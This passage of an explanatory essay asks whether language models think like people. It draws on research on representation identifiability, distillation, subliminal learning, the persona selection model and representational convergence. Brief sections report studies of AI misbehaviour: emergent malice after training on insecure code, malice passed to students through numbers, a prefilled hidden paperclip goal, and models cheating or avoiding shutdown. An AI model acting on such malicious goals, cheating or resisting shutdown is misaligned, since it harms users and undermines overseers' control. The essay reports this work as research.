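In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the logit distance. They shift each model's scores to average zero, square the difference between the two models' scores for each token, add up the squares, average the total over texts and take the square root. In the four-token example, the "stove" text has scores of 3, 0, −3 and 0 in the first model and 3, 0, 0 and −3 in the second. The differences are 0, 0, −3 and 3, so the logit distance is √18, or about 4.2. At a ρ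 of 10 it is about 14, so the logit distance grows with ρ while the KL divergence shrinks.

The 2026 paper proves that the mean canonical correlation between two models' embeddings is at least

1 − d² / (M × μ),

where d is the logit distance and μ measures how much the first model's scores vary from text to text in the direction where they vary least, among the M directions it uses. If d is small compared with this variation, the embeddings must be close to linear maps of each other.

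A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the multiplier even larger.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested what this means for distillation. They trained a teacher network on pictures of birds, using both the kind of bird and a visible attribute such as the colour of its crest. Student networks then learned to match the teacher's predictions about the kind of bird. Students trained with KL divergence named the right kind 93% of the time, slightly better than the teacher's 91%. But a linear classifier could identify the attribute from these students' embeddings only 6% of the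 time, compared with 92% for the teacher's embeddings and about 3% for random guessing. For students trained on the logits, the classifier identified the attribute 72% or 75% of the time, depending on the loss.

So a student can copy its teacher's answers and lose most of the concepts behind them, at least in a form that is easy to read. This is relevant to Cannell's claim that language models are distillations of human brains. A language model can't learn by matching people's logits, because a text records the word the writer chose and not how the writer would have scored the others. But people write about birds' crest colours as well as their names, so predicting text requires much more of a student than predicting these labels did. The researchers have not yet tried the experiment on language models.

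### Earlier layers

These theorems cover only the last layer, but the internal model that Cannell and his critic disagreed about is mostly in earlier layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to those layers. If the outputs of the whole network are identifiable, and the part of the network after a given layer hardly stretches or squeezes distances, the activity at that layer is nearly the same in every perfectly trained network, apart from a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

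The later part must be bi-Lipschitz, which means that if two nearby states of the chosen layer are 1 apart, the outputs they lead to are between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L apart, where L is small. The mismatch between two networks is then at most √(2L + L²) multiplied by constants that don't depend on the network. The match is exact when L is 0, but the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, because the square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

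Where this result holds, it is stronger than the theorem about the last layer, because rotations, reflections and shifts leave all distances unchanged. Models with equal outputs would then have representations with similar geometry. But language models probably don't meet the condition. It fails whenever a later layer discards a detail, because two slightly different states then lead to the same output. A network that predicts the next token presumably discards a great deal, including most of what distinguishes two texts that continue in the same way. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although they note that some common training techniques bring networks closer to meeting it. Their theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

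The researchers compared two copies of a small Pythia language model, trained separately on the same data. After the best linear map, the average mismatch was 13% of the largest distance within the representation. With only rotations, reflections, shifts and an overall rescaling, it was 15%. The researchers call the linear match excellent, but it was considerably worse than the 4% mismatch they found for a pair of masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. These theorems don't establish how similar large pretrained models are in practice.

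### The same picture from different networks

Networks with matching outputs can have very different earlier layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this by comparing small networks that each draw a single image. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting any neuron's activity across the pixels also produces a picture, which makes it unusually easy to see how the network builds up the image.

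Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull, and the outputs matched, but the internal representations were very different. In the evolved network, many neurons corresponded to meaningful parts or symmetries of the picture, and changing one particular weight smoothly opened the skull's mouth. The trained network's representations were fragmented, and changing its weights mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

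Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. For example, changing someone's hair colour might also change the trees behind them. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They suspect that large models trained in the usual way are often fractured and entangled.

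The skull is strong evidence that equal outputs can come from very different internals, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. General rules help a language model predict text it hasn't seen, but they don't help a network that draws one picture, because it never gets a new input. Kumar and colleagues accept that the skull is a toy example and that gradient descent needn't always give this result. They expect fracture to do the most harm where training data are sparse, such as at the edge of human knowledge, which is also the case that worries Bensinger.

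In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) answer another possible objection, that the difference doesn't matter if the outputs are the same. Both worked on the earlier paper, so this is a follow-up and not an independent check. They asked what happens when the networks keep learning.

Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, a V shape. They built one network by hand so that a single weight sets the slope of both arms, and trained others from scratch to draw the same V. They then trained each network to change the slope and change it back, many times, showing it only the right arm. If the new slope is 1.1, the left arm in the hand-built network should follow the right one, so its height at x = −2 goes from 2 to 2.2 and back to 2. In a network with entangled weights, each change to the right arm can disturb the left arm in an unrelated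 way, and the damage can build up.

The hand-built networks forgot the left arm much less, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on images. The advantage depended on the new lesson fitting the network's existing rule and not being too large a change. Lehman and Stanley also found that fresh networks forgot less if they were trained to copy the better representations, which suggests that the representation itself reduces forgetting. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but the result means that two systems can produce all the same outputs now but different ones after more training, such as post-training.

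### What carries over to brains

The identifiability theorems apply to models from one family that share a vocabulary, score tokens with dot products and make the same predictions, as they would if training brought them all to the same optimum. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't cover even two language models with different vocabularies. Brains meet its conditions far less well. As far as anyone knows, they have no fixed list of tokens and no softmax. The guessing game of Shlegeris and colleagues also showed that people don't make the same predictions as language models.

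So the theorems give Cannell no reason to expect a brain's representations to be a linear map of a language model's, and for the same reason, the counterexamples don't rule this out. Researchers who compare brains with networks often fit a linear map between them. This may be a sensible method, but no theorem of this kind justifies it.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy ends up with the same representations, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if those representations also match the true causes of the data. Structural identifiability could also support the claim that language models have human-like internal models. If brains and language models both recovered the true causes behind what they observe, they would resemble each other even though they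 belong to different families.

Copies of a network can all represent their inputs the same way without representing the true causes separately. Suppose a set of pictures shows a white square that varies only in position and size. Every copy might represent each picture by two numbers, position plus size and position minus size. The copies would agree perfectly, but neither number would be one of the true causes.

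Nelson and colleagues need further assumptions to get from agreement to the true causes. The causes must vary independently and not follow a bell curve, the process that turns causes into data must roughly preserve distances, and the network must be able to reconstruct its input perfectly. A standard statistical method, independent component analysis, can then separate position from size. They applied this method to a large network trained on microscope images of cells, to separate biological differences from accidental ones between batches. On new batches, the score for detecting whether someone had altered the gene MTOR rose from 0.66 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling the data alone accounted for more than half of this gain.

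Text is a much harder case. Its causes include facts about the world and its writers' thoughts, and these don't vary independently, because what people think depends partly on the facts. Different thoughts can also produce the same sentence. Someone may write "I'm fine" because they are well or because they don't want to talk, and no method can determine which from those words alone.

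## Does learning to predict people make a system like a person?

Cannell's remaining reason to expect language models to resemble people was that the models are distillations of the human brains that produced their training text. Distillation, or training one network on another's outputs, is a standard way to transfer abilities. If it also works when people produce the outputs, language models could resemble people even if P1 to P3 are all false.

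A language model differs somewhat from an ordinary student network, though, because its training text doesn't show how likely a writer was to choose other words. In a large enough collection of text, the frequencies of people's choices partly make up for this. The text also has many authors, and a prediction averaged over British and American writers may match neither group, as with "hob" in the earlier example. Unlike the writer, a perfect student of human text therefore has to work out who is writing.

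What people write also depends on things other than their minds. When someone types up a month of rainfall figures, the figures record the weather, and a network that learns to predict them learns more about rain than about the typist.

So the distillation argument also needs the premise that networks learn to predict what people write by reproducing some of the thinking behind it.

### Copying the mind instead of learning like one

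Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed something close to this premise. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he starts by asking why language models learn a great deal from predicting the next token, while video models seem to learn much less from predicting the next frame, even though video shows the physical world directly.

Levine proposes that language models acquire their abilities by observing the human mind and copying what it does. If so, their success may not mean that their simple learning algorithm resembles the brain's. On this view, training on text is a very indirect way of scanning brains. Levine compares the models' situation to that of Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall, with text as the shadow cast by human thought.

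If Levine is right, language models may resemble people in some of what they have learned but not in how they learned it. In that case, their success gives little support to P2 or P3. We would also expect them to do better at things people have already worked out and written down than at learning something new from raw experience.

The contrast with video is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Text is much more condensed than video, and developers have put more effort into getting language models to reason. The contrast has also weakened. In September 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the video model Veo 3 could solve some simple mazes and other visual puzzles without specific training on them.

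### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument against this view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting a person's text is a different and harder task than being the person who writes it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Suppose an entry reads 8633, 89, 97. The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a reader who has seen only 8633 must factor it to know that 89 comes next. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product.

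Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Researchers learn the results they report from an experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate them. A person may spend an hour on a verse, while a model gets one pass through its layers for each token. People also make mistakes, and a predictor has to know which ones they will make. An actor who could predict all your mistakes could reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone as you are.

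In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs (the family of models behind ChatGPT) ended up thinking as people do. His examples show that the loss can keep falling after a model has matched the people who wrote the text, but they show less clearly that the model must think differently from people. A later review pointed out that this conclusion depends on whether the tasks differ, not on which is harder.

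Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that GPTs would think in ways very unlike humans, but doubted that the difficulty of the task was much evidence about models far from perfect performance. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games may be choosing at random, so we can't infer anything about how it works from the difficulty of perfect play.

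Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that with no limit on performance this task is about as hard as predicting the internet. He thought the relevant differences were in the data, the architecture and the limits on each system. Depending on these, a model might come to think like a person, or it might predict the person's words in a very inhuman way.

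Kulveit also distinguished systematic mistakes from random ones. Random mistakes aren't worth much effort to predict, but the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that causes it. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry, and so answers 75 to 47 + 38. A model could predict her answers by adding each column and ignoring the carry, which takes far less memory than storing her answer to every sum.

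If the model is only 70% sure that the pupil forgets to carry, it should give 75 a probability of 0.7 and 85 a probability of 0.3. To do that, it needs both her procedure and the correct one. The model would then share an algorithm with the pupil without being bad at arithmetic. This seems to me the most plausible way that prediction could produce human-like parts inside a system that isn't like any one person.

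Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *via* predicting it. He proposed a way to find out how much of a model's ability comes from copying people's steps of reasoning. One can have a model predict how a news story will turn out, then have it predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning.

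In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM on school maths problems. It solved about 18% when it answered directly, and about 57% when the examples in its prompt included written-out reasoning. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation a model gets by writing more tokens, rather than from copying human reasoning. But changing a step in a model's written reasoning can change its answer, which suggests that the model uses the steps. Its algorithm therefore resembles a person's, although only at the level of steps that people write down. The comparison applies less well to recent models, which learn much of their written reasoning through reinforcement learning.

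### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk person in a particular bar. She might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she wouldn't get drunk.

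They then suppose that someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as gradient descent adjusts a network. They think she would still stay sober, because getting drunk would make her thinking sloppy. She might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and the adjustments would steer her away from drunkenness because it made her predictions worse. Similarly, a model that predicts people's accounts of taking drugs shouldn't develop a drugged mind, because it might then expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

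This is a good argument against a predictor as a whole taking on the state of whoever it predicts, but it doesn't rule out that some part of the predictor works as that person does. Alcohol reaches the whole brain, but a network could represent a drunk person's confusion in one part of its activity and keep track of who is speaking in another. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such parts, and say that even when simulation is the best way to predict something, the simulation usually doesn't take over the rest of the predictor.

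Drunkenness is also a convenient example because it makes almost any mental task harder. Many other human characteristics would help with prediction, such as being able to play chess when predicting chess players, or being able to follow arguments when predicting them. So it is plausible that being drunk would hurt prediction, but this doesn't show that human thinking in general would.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to expect a difference, even for a state like anger. People often predict an angry friend by imagining being angry themselves, which works because both have the same kind of brain. A network starts out with nothing like a human brain, so it can't use itself as a template and has to learn about anger from the outside. They add that efficient reasoning about a complicated event usually involves tracking many possibilities and doesn't resemble a detailed simulation.

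A network has no ready-made template, but it could learn one from trillions of tokens. Simulation can also account for uncertainty. Weather forecasters estimate the chance of rain by running dozens of detailed simulations from slightly different starting conditions and counting how many produce rain. A language model has too little computation per token to simulate a brain cell by cell, but it might simulate people at the coarser level of what they believe, want and feel.

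The lack of a template also makes the comparison with an actress misleading in one respect. She had a mind of her own before she went to the bar, but a network has random weights before pretraining, so whatever does the predicting is itself a product of learning to predict. Some of Yudkowsky's critics argue that gradient descent most likely produces the simplest arrangement that gives the trained behaviour, and that this arrangement needn't include a performer with separate aims. Their argument is a reason to doubt that the network has hidden goals, but the simplest arrangement could still work very differently from a person.

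### Aliens, brain scans and program logs

The LessWrong writer Max H claimed more generally that a system can predict a process well without working in a similar way. He also denied that current language models are distillations of human minds. Three of his thought experiments vary the source of the training data.

A network could be trained to predict the logs that computer programs write as they run. A person given this task might guess what the program does and run it mentally, or might instead memorise many kinds of logs and fill in the gaps between them. Max H thought a GPT would probably do something closer to memorising, although its early layers could in principle work out the program and its later layers could run a few steps of it.

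He added that even people who run a Python program mentally don't do so as a computer does, since they don't translate each line into instructions for a processor. But whether the person and the computer use the same algorithm depends on the level of detail. If a program starts with 3 and doubles it twice, both go from 3 to 6 to 12, so they use the same algorithm at the level of the Python code, though not at the level of the hardware. A language model and a writer could likewise use the same algorithm at one level and different ones at a lower level.

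In another thought experiment, each token encodes a piece of a brain scan, and the network learns to predict the next piece. Max H suggested that such a network might mimic people better than current models do, and asked whether it would also share more of the brain's design. It might, because the scans record part of what happens between a person's input and output, while text records only the output. But the scans he had in mind measure blood flow averaged over several seconds and a large number of neurons, so many different mechanisms could still produce the same data.

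Max H also imagined aliens who train a model on their own internet, and asked whether it would think more like the aliens or like our language models. Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, has argued in reply to this sort of example that the algorithm a network learns depends heavily on its data, not just its architecture. The same network can learn real labels for a set of pictures, which helps it label new pictures, or memorise random labels, which doesn't.

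Davis compares a model trained on English with one trained on Klingon, the language of a fictional species in *Star Trek*. The English model can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, but the Klingon model can't, because it has learned nothing about people. The opposing view is that much of what the two models learn would be the same, since chemistry and mathematics are the same for humans and Klingons. Both models would also write whole computer programs one token at a time without getting tired, and start each session with no memory of the last.

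These two claims are compatible, since models could process text in the same way and still have very different contents. Davis's argument gives good reason to think that models and people have similar information, because a model of English has to contain a lot about people. It gives less reason to think that they use similar algorithms, because a network's algorithm can depend on its data without being the algorithm that produced the data.

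Davis also pointed out that a prediction can guide actions. If a developer connects the English model to a computer and has it do whatever it predicts a decent person would do, its actions depend on its knowledge of human morality. The model may not want to do the right thing, but as long as its predictions are accurate, it will act much like a person who does.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, develops the comparison with acting into a theory of AI assistants. It proposes that a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems, and that post-training then picks out and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In this theory, one can predict much of what an AI assistant does from the Assistant's character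 traits, just as one can predict what someone in a novel will do.

It distinguishes a character from its author, which Cannell and his critic mostly didn't do. The Assistant is the character and the network is the author, so the Assistant may be human-like even if the network isn't.

Some of the evidence comes from unexpected effects of further training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to the persona theory, the training changed the model's representation of the Assistant's character.

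Suppose the model gives 98% weight to an honest Assistant, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs by accident, and 2% to a malicious one, who leaves a hole in half of them. After one insecure program, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the malicious character from 2% to about 51%. But if the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would have written it, the weight would stay at 2%. Real models behave in roughly this way. They don't become broadly malicious when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

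Assistants also sometimes talk as if they were people. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's response with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this particular goal, so the model probably learned it from pretraining text.

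Models also behave in ways that are less human. Some have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that these errors occur when the network fails to portray a sensible character, as an author who is bad at maths might accidentally write a mathematician who makes mistakes. This may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

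The theory is also relevant to the actress example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions tended to be worse when it did. So a system that portrays a state can also show the impairments that come with it. Poor decisions are the correct prediction for a panicking player, so this isn't a direct counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares. Getting stuck in the game could also have caused both the panicky language and the bad decisions. But if a character's panic affects its decisions, someone who relies on the system will suffer the consequences whether or not anything behind the character panics.

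In another experiment, the researchers wrote a message in which the user flips a coin to decide whether Claude will solve a simple probability problem (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the rest of the user's message, where the Assistant isn't speaking. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it tended to favour the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it was built from usually gave each side about 50%.

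Here something about the character seems to have leaked into predictions about the rest of the world and made them worse. The leak appeared only after post-training, which rewards things other than prediction, so it is consistent with the claim that training for prediction discourages leaks. But we can't assume that an assistant keeps its predictions separate from its character.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the network is like an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. One possibility in between is a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, even though none of the characters has that aim.

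The character a language model plays as an assistant may account for most of its goal-directed behaviour, for two reasons. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and gradient descent can probably reuse existing characters more easily than it can build a new kind of agent. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks have become superhuman at chess and Go without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a character in a text.

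### What a student inherits from its teacher

Distillation experiments test more directly whether a student model takes on its teacher's characteristics. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers in the expected format, then trained a student on the rest. The student was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano that had received no instruction about owls.

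The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. In another experiment, the teacher had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

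The preferences mostly failed to pass between different base models. For example, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 didn't pick them up from GPT-4.1 nano's numbers. The main exception was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that apparently started from the same weights.

A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have two weights, a and b, that start at 0. Each network's output for numbers is 2a + b, and its liking for owls is 5a. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 0.1, which raises its liking for owls to 0.5 and its output for numbers to 0.2. The student is then trained to match that 0.2. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so a moves twice as far as b, and they end at 0.08 and 0.04. The student's liking for owls is now 0.4, although it was trained only on numbers.

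In a network with a different random start, the weights have different effects. Suppose another student has the same output for numbers, but its liking for owls is 5a − 10b. Training changes its weights in the same way, and it matches the teacher's numbers just as well, but its liking for owls stays at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for small steps. If a student shares its teacher's starting weights, a small enough step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move it away from the teacher overall. They also trained small networks that read handwritten digits. One student, which shared its teacher's starting weights, saw only images of random noise and learned to match extra teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It could then identify more than half of real digits, while a student with different starting weights couldn't.

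Later work has made the effect look less mysterious and less robust. In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, as did small changes such as rewording the prompts. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reported that favourable attitudes, for example to New York City or Ronald Reagan, can pass between different families of models through ordinary-looking text. This is less surprising than transfer through numbers, because ordinary text can express an attitude in its choice of words and topics.

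A brain and a language model don't share a starting point, so Cannell can't rely on this route. A model won't pick up a writer's hidden traits just by training on their text, but it can learn whatever the text gives evidence of. That is a great deal, since people write about their reasoning, their feelings and each other. But the bird experiment by Nielsen and colleagues suggests that a student may lose even concepts its teacher used if it doesn't need them to match the teacher's answers. Distillation therefore gives some reason to expect a model to resemble people in what they put into words, and much less reason to expect a resemblance in what leaves no trace in their writing.

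None of these experiments closely resembles pretraining. The owl students had brief extra training on numbers, while a model that learns from trillions of words has far more evidence about its teachers.

### From human concepts to human goals

Neither side in the 2023 exchange thought that giving a model human concepts through distillation would be enough to give it human goals. Cannell had made this point about both people and AIXI agents. His opponents thought a system could understand exactly what people want without caring about it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand honesty well because his work depends on knowing what honest people would say and believe.

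Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting a feeling is different from having it, and they apply this to kindness. They expect that a model trained only on the kindest things people have written might speak beautifully and move its users to tears, but that it would still be performing. Their argument shows that kind words aren't proof of kind motives, but training on kind text could still affect a model's motives.

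In a 2025 essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that pretraining probably gives a model concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before post-training shapes what the model does. This makes it more likely that the model's motives will be built around those concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with other desires. Carlsmith replies that evolution couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic success, because until recently nobody had the concept. He argues that developers don't face this obstacle when they train a model to be honest, because the model probably already has the concept of honesty.

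Some evidence suggests that the training text affects more than a model's vocabulary. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well to the pretraining data. The resulting assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. This is evidence only about behaviour. A model could have learned what people expect an AI to do without adopting it as a goal, although a model that did care about behaving well would presumably give the same result.

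Carlsmith accepts that knowing a concept is different from being moved by it, and he still finds it plausible that AI systems have alien motives. He mentions some OpenAI models whose written reasoning at times repeated odd phrases about illusions and watchers while they were deciding whether to cheat. But he thinks people who treat such cases as evidence of alien minds should also count the many cases in which models behave well in new situations. When he wrote, most of the bad behaviour he knew of served easily recognisable goals, such as finishing a task or avoiding a shutdown, though he warned that this could change fast.

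His standard of likeness is looser than Cannell's or the critic's. He cares about the overall pattern of behaviour, including in unfamiliar situations, and not about whether the circuits that produce it work as a brain does. He compares AI assistants to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a model with somewhat alien motives might reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power, provided that its motives hold up in the situations it actually meets.

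Carlsmith doesn't extend this to an AI that pursues long-term goals with enormous power. He agrees that small differences in values could be disastrous in that case. He also thinks that depending on alien motives in systems smarter than people is extremely dangerous, and wants any period in which we do so to be short.

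## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

Cannell argued that few designs for a predictor are efficient, so brains and networks should end up with similar ones. Researchers can test part of this by comparing networks alone. If there are few good ways to represent the world, networks that differ in design and training should represent it similarly, and more similarly as they improve. The identifiability theorems don't settle whether this happens, because they cover models that make the same predictions, and a network trained on photographs doesn't predict words.

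### Three measures of similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the two networks may have different numbers of activations, and the first number in one has no special connection with the first number in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned pictures and treat each picture and its caption as the same input.

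Suppose two models each represent four things by a single number.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

For each input, the mutual nearest neighbours score takes the k closest inputs in each model and finds the share that the two models have in common. It then averages these shares over all inputs. In both models, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the bus, so with k at 1 the score is 1, the highest possible.

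Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between all pairs of inputs. Researchers list these distances for each model, then correlate the two lists, usually by rank. The cat and the bus are 6 apart in model A but 3 apart in model B, while the dog and the car are 3 apart in A and 6 apart in B. The rank correlation over all six pairs is only 0.43.

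For centred kernel alignment (CKA), researchers shift each model's numbers so that they average zero, then multiply the numbers for every pair of inputs. (With longer lists, they take the dot product.) If K and L are the resulting tables for the two models, then

CKA = (sum of K × L) / √(sum of K² × sum of L²),

where each sum runs over all the entries. Here CKA is 0.64. It would be 1 if one model's arrangement were a rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. So two models can agree perfectly about which things are neighbours and still disagree about how far apart things are.

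### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and text as two kinds of shadow cast by the world.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Models that did well on more of 19 test tasks represented the photographs more alike than weaker models did. But 60 of the 78 were ResNets, a single family of designs, trained with contrastive methods, which teach a network to tell inputs that belong together from inputs that don't. Some of these 60 had seen only artificial images, so the strong models may have agreed partly because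 they had all learned from realistic ones.

More surprisingly, language models and vision models also show some similarity. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia and compared the best-matching layers in each pair of models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, even for vision models trained without captions. However, the highest score was 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched, when about 0.1 would match by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

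They also report, from a small comparison, that the distances between 20 colour words in language models roughly match how different the colours look to people. So do distances calculated from how often pixels of two colours occur close together in photographs.

A mathematical argument shows how this could happen. In an idealised world, certain contrastive learners give two observations a and b a similarity of

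ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))],

up to a constant. If kettles and teapots each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is ln 10, or about 2.3. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, then the frequencies are the same in pictures and in text. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only text will both arrive at 2.3.

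Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that a belief in free speech is easy to write down but hard to photograph, and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. The proof also applies to contrastive learners, not to models trained on next-token prediction.

### Why there might be few good solutions

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence: task generality, capacity and simplicity bias.

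Task generality is the idea that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. This is plausible, but many may still remain. A machine that has to add numbers up to 99 can't use the table of 2,500 entries, but it could use one with 10,000.

Capacity matters because a larger network can express more solutions. If there is a single best representation, two large networks may both learn it where two small ones would learn different compromises. But this assumes that a single best representation exists, which is much of what the argument is supposed to show.

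Larger networks can also express more solutions that are needlessly complicated. But networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this simplicity bias to grow with size, which would keep larger networks away from those solutions. However, what counts as simple depends on the machine, as it did for the Solomonoff inductor, so a solution that is simple for a transformer may not be simple for a brain.

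The paper also cautions that systems built for one narrow task might not converge, and that robotics has not yet shown the same trend. It adds that researchers may push their systems towards human-like representations because they want to imitate human reasoning, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. In that case, convergence would reflect researchers' choices more than the number of good solutions.

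Some critics object to the idea of a shared endpoint. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that the probability distribution over events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of this kind can't determine what a representation is about. For example, if every photograph of a wolf has snow in it, two networks might group the same photographs together, one because of the wolves and the other because of the snow.

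### Calibrating the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that the CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions a network's activity spreads over. If two networks' activity spreads evenly over 100 dimensions, CKA on 1,024 inputs will average about 0.10 even when their representations are unrelated. The chance score for overlap between ten nearest neighbours is about 0.01 at any width. The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search for the best match, so they are more likely to match well by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers have 2,304.

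To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and found the best score over all pairs of layers again. They repeated this many times and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. A raw score s above the threshold then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and any other score becomes zero. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

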